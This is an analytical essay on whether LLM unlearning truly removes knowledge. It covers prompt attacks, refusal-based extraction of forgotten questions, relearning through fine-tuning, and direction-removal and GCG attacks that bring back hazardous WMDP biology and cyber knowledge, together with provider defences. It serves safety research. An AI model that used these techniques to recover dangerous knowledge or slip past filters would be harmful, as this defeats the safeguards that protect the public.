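The unprotected base model scored 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had lowered recovery by only 3 to 15 points. Yet the same models had done well on forget quality, the standard TOFU measure, with 0.999 for SimNPO and 0.765 for RMU, the weakest of the four. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, but a test with only 40 questions can easily miss a difference that exists.

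Elaborate prompts added little. Simply asking for the full factual answer succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, compared with 85% to 90% for prompts written to look like operator instructions. The multiple-choice style did worst, whereas multiple choice leaked most in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. The two results may not conflict, because Gupta and colleagues compared each reply with a full written answer, and their one published example of the multiple-choice style asks for a summary of possible answers without offering any options.

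Gupta and colleagues report no attack score for a reference model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 73% to 84% is knowledge that survived unlearning. In their showcase example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model never trained on data about him might well guess the same from his name.

A result in *BLADE* suggests that this problem is large. A smaller Llama model retrained without the data on the same two authors still scored 0.41 on questions about them, using ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two texts share the same wording. An answer naturally repeats words from the question, so it overlaps with the right answer even when the facts are wrong. The scores from Gupta and colleagues' judge correlated closely with ROUGE-L (0.92), so a reference model would probably have passed the 0.2 threshold on many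 questions. The excess recovery is therefore likely to be well below the reported figures.

The human check of the judge supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the model had said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the reply at 0.739. In another, the reply gave the right answer but scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Moving the threshold would not fix this, since the false answer about the parents outscored all but one of the six replies that the human reader counted as leaks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the ten replies, which they picked for variety, are far too few to estimate the judge's error rate.

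The forget set is small as well. Each cell in the table is based on 40 replies about two people, so a single reply changes it by 2.5 points, and the gaps between the averages for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO mean little. The attack also used a judge that had learned the right answers, so the program could stop rewriting a prompt once it got a correct reply. A chat user has no such judge and sees only a series of confident replies, some of them invented.

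Some of the recovery is certainly real. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had shaped his style, which nobody could have guessed. Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of the other successes either. If they did, the same questions should have leaked from every method, but the correlations between the methods' leakage scores ranged from about zero to 0.29, although noise in the judge would also lower them. The study is good evidence that prompts can bring back text a model was supposed to have forgotten, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

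Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. They warn against comparing this directly with the other results, because here a leak meant a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the scoring compared foreign-language replies with English answers, a correct reply in Hindi would share almost no words with its target. They also give no multilingual score for the unprotected model, which may have been unable to answer in those languages. The low leak rate is therefore weak evidence that changing language is a poor attack.

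### Strings found on another model

*BLADE* tests its unlearning method against four attacks that it calls black-box: reworded questions, two jailbreak templates, membership tests, and character strings found by the GCG search. Anyone with a chat window can use the first two. Membership tests are meant to detect whether a given text was in the training data. Most versions in *BLADE* need the probability of each token in that text, which a service may not return, and one needs the size of the model's gradient, which only someone with the weights can compute.

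A threat model limited to chat access rules out the version that relies on gradient size, because that size has to be measured on the target model itself. Chat users can still reuse an adversarial string that GCG found on an open model.

*BLADE* reports the lowest GCG success rate of the methods it compared when the model had to forget two authors, and a competitive rate for the larger forget sets. These results are direct evidence about chat users only if GCG searched for its strings on a model other than the unlearned one. If it searched on the unlearned model itself, a successful string shows a weakness that attackers with the weights can exploit, and someone would still have to test whether strings found on another model work.

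### What refusals give away

All these attackers already know what to ask about. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to recover the forgotten questions. Many unlearning methods lead a model to refuse, so an unexpected refusal can suggest that the model was made to forget the answer. If a clinical assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the user learns something about the patient from the refusal alone.

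The attacker sees only text and lacks the forget set, but has a collection of prompts that the model was not made to forget. The attacker takes names and question patterns from that collection, combines them into questions, and watches for refusals. The attacker also keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each pattern is, and uses most of the questions on the promising combinations. The attack assumes that the forgotten person also appears in the retained prompts, as would happen if a provider removed someone's private details and kept the public ones.

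Au and colleagues tried this on three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, with three unlearning methods and three datasets, including TOFU. When the forget set covered one person, or one pair in the dataset about relationships, the attack identified the target every time. It also reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset. A reconstruction counted if another language model judged that it had the same topic as the original question, even if the wording differed. Between 32% and 42% of the questions the attack proposed were not in the forget set.

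The attack needed at most 5,000 questions on TOFU, and about half as many when it stopped early. Au and colleagues report that it used up to 99.7% fewer questions than trying every combination, but that baseline counts thousands of near-identical question patterns separately. They had already merged the patterns and kept 30, which make only 6,690 combinations with the 223 names. Most of the reduction comes from that merging, and the rest from the search. A patient user or a simple program could send 5,000 questions unless the provider limited them.

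Models that scored well on the usual tests were still vulnerable to the attack. On the dataset about relationships, answers from models unlearned with NPO had no overlap with the forgotten ones, yet the attack reconstructed 96% of the questions. Excess recovery of the answers could therefore be zero even when an attacker can recover most of the questions. This matters little for hazardous knowledge, since nobody learns much from a chatbot's refusal to discuss dangerous pathogens, but someone who asked for personal data to be deleted may have wanted to hide the request itself.

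A model that invents an answer, as the retrained model did in the paired test, gives no such signal, but it may spread falsehoods about a real person. Thaker and colleagues note that a fixed refusal fails TOFU's standard of behaving like the retrained model, and they leave open whether refusing or inventing an answer is better.

### Why filters count as a defence here

A claim that chat users cannot recover some knowledge applies to the whole service, including whatever the provider places around the model. The claim is true if no text they can send produces the knowledge, even if the weights still hold all of it. Filters on questions and replies are therefore a legitimate defence against these users, and Thaker and colleagues think such guardrails may work better in practice than changing the weights.

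They tested the idea by training a simple classifier to block hazardous questions before the model could answer them. On questions held back from the classifier's training, WMDP biology accuracy was 31.7%, about the same as the 31.2% under RMU, which alters the model's weights. The classifier did far less harm to ordinary virology, where accuracy stayed at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% under RMU. It was less effective on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 28.2% under RMU.

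But the classifier worked only because its training data included other questions from the same tests. When Thaker and colleagues trained it on the scientific articles and other texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning, it did no better than chance. The classifier in the first version of ECO had a similar weakness. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the word "college" appeared only before harmless ones. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, which a chat user has no reason to include, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

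A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and add something to each prompt, such as worked examples with a wrong answer or a learned set of numbers that steers the model away from a topic. Gupta and colleagues tested one method of each type. With 20 authors to forget, both scored below 0.01 on forget quality, while NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored above 0.94.

Asking for the answer in a different format can defeat a filter that checks only the output, according to work by Glukhov and colleagues that Thaker and colleagues cite. If the service shows the model's reasoning, the filter has to check that too. A blunt filter also makes unlearned topics easier to find, because it gives the same refusal every time. But the provider controls the chat service, so it can limit the number of questions, look for accounts that send thousands of similar ones, and update a filter the day someone publishes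 a way around it.

None of these measures is enough against the other attacker classes. A weight holder runs the model without the provider's filters, and an insider may be able to switch them off or bypass them. A fine-tuning customer still has to go through the filters but can change the model, for instance by training it to answer in a form the filters do not recognise.

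## What does a fine-tuning customer gain, and what can the provider still do?

Companies pay to fine-tune a hosted model when they want it to sort their documents, translate in a particular style or follow instructions it tends to ignore. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. The customer writes example prompts with a good response to each and uploads them as a file, and OpenAI trains one of its models on it. The customer can then prompt the customised model like any other hosted model, but never receives its weights.

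### What each side controls

Besides the data, the customer chooses a few settings. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's programming documentation, hosted on Tessl, lists the number of passes through the data (1 to 50), the number of examples per training step, a multiplier for the step size (0.02 to 2), and the training method.

The provider can still use the filters and account checks it applies to chat users. It can also reject a training file, limit the range of settings, and test or alter the finished model before the customer can use it. By October 2025, OpenAI customers had reported that training files were blocked as unsafe and that finished models failed safety tests.

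OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it is closing its fine-tuning service, and new users can no longer join. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted by a customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The guide lists supervised fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, all dated April 2025, and for no GPT-5 or GPT-6 models. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, says that o4-mini is also available for reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, but that OpenAI plans to shut that model down later in 2026.

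Other companies still sell fine-tuning. In May 2026 Microsoft offered it through its Foundry cloud service on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some services also host open models, which may be too large for customers to train on their own machines.

A developer that sells no fine-tuning has no attackers of this class, so its unlearning claim doesn't have to cover them. When a provider closes its service to new training, customers' existing models can remain in use. OpenAI, for example, will keep running them until it retires the underlying models. If a provider unlearns something from its main model, the copies customers have already trained still contain the knowledge, so the provider has to treat those too.

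### How related text brings back forgotten text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied attackers who can train an unlearned model further but have neither the original model nor the whole forget set. They say attackers could do this training with access to the weights or through a fine-tuning service such as TogetherAI. The training data could be related to the forgotten material but could not contain the answers to the test questions. The experiments used open models without any provider checks, so they show what the training can do when nobody intervenes.

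In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, forget ten of the invented TOFU authors. They picked one book by each author, removed every question and answer that mentioned it from the forget set, and trained the unlearned model on part of the rest. Then they asked it for the missing titles. In one example, the training data named *Promise by the Seine*, by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but not his *Le Petit Sultan*. Before this training, the unlearned model had called the second book "Tensor Law". Afterward, it gave the right title. A model that had never seen the invented title would be very unlikely to guess it.

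The attack recovered more than 70% of the missing keywords when the unlearning had been brief, and fewer when it had gone on longer. On the TOFU benchmark, the attack's success fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A provider therefore can't assume that short or lightweight training is harmless.

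A second group of experiments used only public information. Hu and colleagues chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on their subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions. They trained several unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on this text, then asked each version 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Five unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1.06 and 2.19, and the extra training raised it to between 4.97 (NPO) and 6.2 (gradient ascent).

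Three of the five versions ended up scoring slightly higher than the original model, and recovered knowledge alone can't easily explain that. The grades may be noisy, or the training may have made the model more likely to answer, since the original Zephyr-7B partly declined at least one such question. The grades reflect how relevant and complete GPT-4 judged each reply to be, so a high grade doesn't mean the advice would work in a laboratory.

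An experiment with *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* avoids these problems because it tests for exact wording. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7b-chat memorise an excerpt and then unlearn it. They prompted the model with the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and compared its continuations with the book using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. The score fell from 0.84 before unlearning to 0.19 after gradient ascent. Training on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, raised it to 0.78. When the model was unlearned with NPO instead, the same training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72. Fifteen passages is a small sample, but the novel's sentences can't be worked out from general facts about its characters.

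Hu and colleagues explain the effect with the way these methods work. Unlearning lowers the probability of each token in a forgotten text, given the tokens before it, but may leave the associations between parts of the text in place. They tested this on Llama-2-7b with lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. For any earlier text $x$,

$$\Pr[\text{Anthony Mark}\mid x]=\Pr[\text{Anthony}\mid x]\times\Pr[\text{Mark}\mid x,\text{Anthony}].$$

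After unlearning, the model never wrote the pair. Hu and colleagues then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", which directly raises only the first factor. The second factor also rose, even though "Mark" never appeared in the new data. When the original data had repeated the pair seven times, the model wrote it in 8% of tests after 7 training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With a single repetition, the model never wrote the pair. The attack therefore depends on how strongly the original training had linked the two words.

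It also depends on how closely the attacker's data resembles the forgotten text. In the same setting, English lists ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, lists of English women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%.

RMU behaved differently. Further training easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material. The attack worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered. A provider can keep the layer secret, and customers also cannot choose a single layer to train if the service offers only the settings listed above.

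### Unlearning again after the customer's training

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning, so the method doesn't protect open models, where anyone with the weights can keep whatever further training brings back. A closed provider can let customers fine-tune and then apply unlearning before serving the model, so those customers can't keep what they recover. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers led the work on WMDP, makes this distinction in *AI Safety Newsletter #32*.

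A co-author of *The WMDP Benchmark* later wrote, in an online discussion of attacks on RMU, that the paper was written mostly with this setting in mind. The paper's reasoning supports this. It lists harmful fine-tuning through an API among the threats, and it excludes fine-tuning after unlearning from its threat model because closed providers can always unlearn immediately before serving. On that view, an attack that fine-tunes an RMU model and queries the result directly doesn't refute the paper's claim.

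Li and colleagues did not test this arrangement in their main experiments. They unlearned ready-made chat models such as Zephyr-7B, which no customer had first trained on hostile data. They did try the reverse order, unlearning before further training, on Mistral-7B with CUT, an earlier version of their method. Further training on a cybersecurity corpus restored the model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They describe this corpus in the text as the retain set, which covers subjects such as databases and operating systems, but in the graph's caption as the forget set. The discrepancy matters because only the forget set could have taught the model much about hacking.

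McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested whether a provider can restore unlearning after a customer's training. Their method, K-FADE, looks for the change in the weights that most increases the loss on the forget set for a given amount of change in the model's outputs on the retain set. One step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,G^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta),$$

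where $\nabla L_F$ is the direction in which the forget-set loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each small change in the weights alters the outputs on retain-set text, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would do most damage there. For a model with billions of weights, $G$ is far too large to write down, and K-FADE relies on a compact approximation.

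On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU's results were almost the same. ELM, which trains a model to give harmless but coherent replies on the forgotten subject, did slightly worse on MMLU.

McKinney and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on 1,600 text sequences, in 200 steps of eight. They used three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers, and a small part of the forget set. The models regained nearly all of their WMDP biology performance. For RMU and ELM, even training on the Wikipedia articles restored the original score, a gain of about 34 percentage points that the models can't have learned from general encyclopaedia text.

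This effect is much stronger than the one Hu and colleagues found with unrelated text. One possible reason is that RMU disturbs a model's activations instead of lowering the probability of particular words, and training on almost any normal text may repair that disturbance. K-FADE resisted training on the Wikipedia articles better than RMU and ELM did, perhaps because McKinney and colleagues designed its update to leave outputs on the same kind of text unchanged. Training on such text may therefore do little to reverse the update. Training on biology papers, however, defeated K-FADE as well.

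The remedy is simple. A provider that has unlearned its base model once can store the difference between the weights before and after, and add it to any model that a customer has tuned from the same base:

$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This takes one addition per weight and no new training, whereas the original K-FADE run had to estimate $G$ at each of its eight steps. A provider with thousands of customised models could feasibly apply it to all of them, including those that predate the unlearning.

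Adding the stored update lowered WMDP biology accuracy again, even in models that McKinney and colleagues had trained directly on forget-set text. The K-FADE update carried over better than the RMU and ELM updates. But McKinney and colleagues describe the result as recovering "some" of the unlearning, so a provider can't assume the served model is as safe as the one it first unlearned. It would have to test each model after adding the update and rerun the full unlearning where accuracy is still too high.

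The attack in this experiment also was not adapted to the defence. A customer who knows that the provider will add an update might train for longer, or choose data that makes the update less effective. This is harder for a customer than for someone with the weights, because the customer can't see the update and can only observe the served model's replies. Still, recovery was measured only against an attacker who stops after 200 steps, so the result is weak evidence about one who tries again after each failure.

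### What the customer's own task loses

McKinney and colleagues define the provider's task as serving a model that does well on the customer's data and still withholds the forgotten knowledge. They compare models before and after the added update only by accuracy on WMDP biology, which measures whether the knowledge stays withheld. How much of the customer's improvement survives is still an open question, but the side effects of unlearning suggest which customers would lose most.

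McKinney and colleagues measured those side effects by comparing each unlearned model with the original on replies to 30,000 everyday instructions. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. The average per token was 0.029 for K-FADE, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM. A company that fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts would probably notice little difference.

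A few replies changed completely, which the average doesn't show. K-FADE and RMU both produced gibberish on a narrow range of prompts, mostly about viruses, hacking and computer security, and K-FADE's worst cases tended towards cell biology, virology and genetics. ELM had fewer extreme failures, but the model lost much of its ability to program and answered simple C code with irrelevant remarks. A genetics laboratory or security firm that pays to have a model trained on its documents could find that the provider's update removes much of what the training added. Li and colleagues found that CUT lowered the accuracy of Yi-34B, a larger open model, from 84% to 46% on questions about computer security, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

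These customers are also hard to tell apart from attackers, because both submit biology or security text and want the model to learn more about it. Li and colleagues suggest letting ordinary customers query and fine-tune an unlearned model, while approved customers, such as virologists and security professionals, get API access to the full model after the provider checks their identity and intended use. The provider then makes no unlearning claim for the approved group and relies on having vetted them correctly.

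### Whether screening catches the training data

A filter for dangerous content in training files would not flag Wikipedia articles or a list of facts about Harry Potter's friends. The paragraphs that Hu and colleagues used against WMDP came from public articles. Training on just two general articles about influenza raised one reply about making the virus more dangerous from a grade of 1 to 8, its level before unlearning. Neither they nor McKinney and colleagues submitted their data to a commercial service, so it isn't certain that the files would have passed. But a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject a lot of ordinary medical and educational text.

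An attacker may have more trouble with the format of the training data than with its content. OpenAI's service takes prompts paired with responses, while McKinney and colleagues trained on running text. Hu and colleagues suspect that the form of the data matters, since unlearning on academic articles did not carry over well to a model trained to answer questions. An attacker could rewrite the articles as questions and answers, as any customer with documents to train on might do.

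Limits on the amount of training have a similar weakness. The 1,600 sequences in the K-FADE experiment equal 32 examples repeated 50 times, which the settings in the Tessl copy would have allowed. Services differ in their models and step sizes, so the same number of examples may have more effect on one than on another. But Hu and colleagues' best results on TOFU needed fewer than about 40 steps, so a limit low enough to stop relearning would also block many legitimate jobs.

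A provider can do better by testing the fine-tuned model than by screening the customer's training data. Because the provider knows what it removed, it can ask each customised model the forget-set questions before release, whatever data the customer used. This test would have exposed the recovered knowledge in both studies. It needs several question formats, because an RMU model can start answering multiple-choice questions correctly again while still failing to complete sentences.

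The provider's filters on prompts and replies also remain in place after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues describe prompt filtering as a simple defence against their attack, which sends the same plain questions before and after relearning. An attacker would have to combine relearning with a jailbreak prompt that gets past the filter, and they did not test that combination. The provider can also use its logs to link uploads to later questions, for example when a customer uploads general text about influenza in March and the same account asks questions in April.

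## What can someone who holds the weights do to an unlearned model?

A provider that sells fine-tuning can test each customised model with questions before the customer can use it. Nobody can do that for a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. The provider's filters, logs and account checks don't apply there either, so the only defence is the change that unlearning made to the weights.

Most people in this class got their copy legally. Companies such as Meta publish models for anyone to download, and universities, start-ups and hobbyists run them. The class also includes anyone who obtains the leaked or stolen weights of a closed model. Li and colleagues suggest that developers keep the full model for approved virologists and security professionals. A thief who stole that copy would have no reason to attack the unlearned one.

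With the weights, attackers can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any weight or input would alter the output. They can read and overwrite the activations in every layer while the model processes a question. They can also change, delete or retrain any weight. They can repeat these attacks as often as their computing time allows, and no one logs the failed attempts.

The developer also can't recall a released file or fix it the way a provider can fix a chat filter. People can use an attack invented in 2026 on a model released in 2024, because its weights haven't changed. A claim about weight holders therefore has to hold against attacks invented after the developer made the claim.

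### What each attack requires

A language model processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector. Both unlearning and an attacker can alter this process at any point. Some attacks need only the unlearned model. Others also need the original model, so an attacker who never had that model can't use them.

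| Attack family | What the attacker does | Are the unlearned weights enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Trains the model further | Yes | Some text, which may be unrelated to the forgotten facts |
| Reading intermediate layers | Decodes an answer from activations before the last layer | Yes | For a trained decoder, questions with known answers |
| Changing activations | Dampens or overwrites the interference while the model runs | In principle, though work on RMU studied it by comparison with the original | Text on the forgotten subject |
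| Removing a direction | Takes out of the activations the shift that unlearning put in | No, the original is needed too | Text on the forgotten subject |
| Pruning | Switches off chosen weights or neurons | Yes, but restoring their old values takes the original | A way to choose them |
| Reducing numerical precision | Rounds every weight to a coarser scale | Yes | Nothing |
| Optimising input embeddings | Adjusts the numbers that stand for the prompt | Yes, unless the search copies the original model's activations | An output to aim for |

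### Relearning from almost nothing

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning really differs from ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse but often fails against jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks should recover nothing if unlearning has removed the knowledge, but methods that earlier papers had called ineffective against unlearned models worked when applied carefully. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, or removing specific directions from the activations, recovered most of the hazardous capabilities.

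Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the models the knowledge that came back. Later papers have varied the examples used for relearning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tests the relearning of toxic language with ten forget-set examples and, separately, with 1,000 retain-set examples. The forget-set examples are closer to the forgotten material, but ten are still too few for new learning to explain a full recovery.

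*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, offers one explanation for why so little training is enough. Training spreads a capability across the weights in whatever way helps prediction, and removing it would mean reorganising much of the network. Most unlearning methods change the weights far less than that. They change the model's behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place, so a little further training can make the model use it again.

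The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition, where retraining from scratch takes little enough compute to provide a reference model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget individual training examples and then fine-tuned them on the retain set alone. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a model retrained without those examples stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The retain set contained none of the forgotten examples, so the fine-tuning can't have produced the extra recovery by teaching them again. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

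Scores for language models are harder to interpret. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another LessWrong post, describes fine-tuning six unlearned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. WMDP accuracy rose for five of them. For one of the five, general knowledge scores rose too, so the training had probably repaired the model as a whole. Judging by what the models wrote, only 40–47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. The true share may be higher, because a model can know a fact and still write badly about it. Still, someone who wants usable instructions gets less from such a model than its multiple-choice score suggests.

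### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

Training an unlearned model on unrelated text can't teach it the forgotten facts, but it may be a weak attack. An attacker who knows some of those facts can train the model on them, but then it is hard to tell whether a correct answer was recovered or newly taught. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment that gives the attacker hundreds of forgotten facts and still distinguishes recovered answers from newly taught ones.

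They start from an exact definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had the true year been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if nobody who studies the weights afterwards can tell which of the two years the model once learned. Let $\theta$ be the weights after training, $U$ the unlearning process and $Y$ the answer, treated as a random quantity. Removal then means

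$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Anyone can infer that the organisation isn't a million years old, and no unlearning method should have to prevent that.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one would still have no realistic way to guess the last. They split the facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and unlearn both. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$, trains the model on $T$, and then tests it on $V$. Training on $T$ can't teach the model $V$, because the facts are independent. But if unlearning hid both groups in the same way, training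 that recovers $T$ should also recover $V$.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. Three covered facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of major events in the 20th century, subject areas from the MMLU test, and a version of WMDP from which the researchers had removed questions that shared information or tested skills. The fourth contained random birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a model that has forgotten a fact should fail in either format.

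They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. To score the attack, they compared the unlearned model with the original model after identical retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

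For the three sets of facts from the original training, the rate was above 88% with every method. Because both models get the same retraining, practice at multiple-choice questions doesn't inflate the ratio.

Lucky guesses inflate the recovery rate. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which already counts as a recovery rate of 42%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. The share of knowledge recovered is therefore lower than 88%, but still large.

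The need to preserve the model's other abilities may have limited how much the methods could remove, so Deeb and Roger tested a much stronger version of RMU. Even when it had ruined the model, reducing retain-set accuracy to 25%, retraining on some of the years still brought back many of the others. Unlearning without the retain set often made no difference either.

#### The birthdays

Results differed for the invented birthdays. RMU again hid the facts without removing most of them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. This is the only set for which Deeb and Roger had a true reference model, since the original Llama had never seen the birthdays. After training on some of them, the original Llama scored at most 31.2% on the rest. Part of the gap between that and 25% probably comes from how they scored the attack, taking the best result from six learning rates and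 six passes through the data.

If the fine-tuned model knew almost every birthday before unlearning, a recovery rate of 35% means a score of about 35%, or roughly four points above the reference model. On this test, the two methods came close to removing the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those made in the original training.

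That matters for TOFU, which uses fictional authors that the model also learns about through fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on knowledge from the original training, which is what developers usually want to remove. But one set of birthdays is weak evidence for such a broad difference, and Hu and colleagues recovered TOFU facts when the unlearning had been brief.

#### What a low score would mean

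A high score on $V$ shows that the facts were still in the model, but a low score doesn't show that they were gone, because the attack depends on $T$ and $V$ having been hidden in the same way. Deeb and Roger tested how much this matters by building a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned some people's birthdays by changing only the second half, with the other people's birthdays as the retain set. The facts therefore had to remain in the first half, and the model had to hide them person by person. It scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised its score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

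They also attacked a model protected with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, it was as accurate as the original model given the same training. A developer who tested only one setting could easily have concluded that the protection worked.

The attack might still miss facts that a method had hidden separately, each in a different part of the model. A comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Deeb and Roger's summary of the work, suggests that a method could even lock the knowledge behind a password, so that nobody could extract it from the weights without that password. The retraining test would not detect the knowledge, although it was still there. The model would then not meet the definition of removal, but it would be true that weight holders without the password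 can't recover the knowledge.

The attack doesn't require the original model, so anyone who holds the weights and knows some of the forgotten facts can use it. Such facts are easy to find for biology, where much of the material is in textbooks, and harder to find for one person's private records. The attack also works only for facts. Deeb and Roger note that nobody could easily split an ability such as programming into independent halves, so a claim to have removed a skill needs a different test.

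*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), a paper on a newer unlearning method, treats the result as definitive proof that the tested methods had not removed the facts. That is a fair reading for knowledge from the original training.

### Noise, and how to take it out

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, describes RMU's random push on the activations as flooding the residual stream with "junk", which makes the model incoherent on hazardous subjects. Removing the junk with a simple change to the activations mostly restored the model's coherence. Coherent text can still be wrong, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the knowledge survived.

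A large enough push in almost any direction apparently keeps later layers from using the knowledge. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. This lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2%, while the random direction lowered it to 25.6%. The truthfulness version also did better on a test of truthful answers.

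But the direction has to stay the same throughout unlearning. According to Dang and colleagues, drawing a new one at every step would pull the activations in unrelated directions and leave the model close to the original. RMU therefore needs a consistent shift, which an attacker can measure and remove.

Łucki and colleagues adapted this attack from earlier work on refusals, which had found that a model's tendency to refuse often depends on a single direction. As Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs text from the forget set through both models and compares their average activations. For layer $\ell$, the unlearning direction is

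$$v_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in D_f}h_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in D_f}h_\ell^{\text{original}}(x),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations on text $x$. While the unlearned model runs, the attacker removes whatever part of its activations lies along $v_\ell$. The weights don't change.

For RMU this should do little collateral damage. Dang and colleagues prove that a direction drawn evenly from all those in a $d$-dimensional space overlaps with any given meaningful direction by more than $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most

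$$2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

Zephyr-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the random direction has about a 1% chance of having a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a given direction the model needs. Deleting the random direction therefore removes very little that the model needs.

### When the original model is missing

The second term in the formula for $v_\ell$ comes from the original model, so an attacker with only the unlearned weights can't compute it. The enhanced version of GCG also requires the original model. GCG is an automated search for strings that make a model answer, and the plain version had seemed ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed the search's goal to finding a string that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original.

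Researchers can use both attacks because the models they study are public. The note on RMU, for example, compares Zephyr-7B with an unlearned version that anyone can download from the same site. An attacker with both files would have no reason to attack the unlearned model, since the original will answer the questions. On such a pair, direction removal is a good test of whether the knowledge is still in the unlearned weights, but it isn't a threat that the unlearned model creates.

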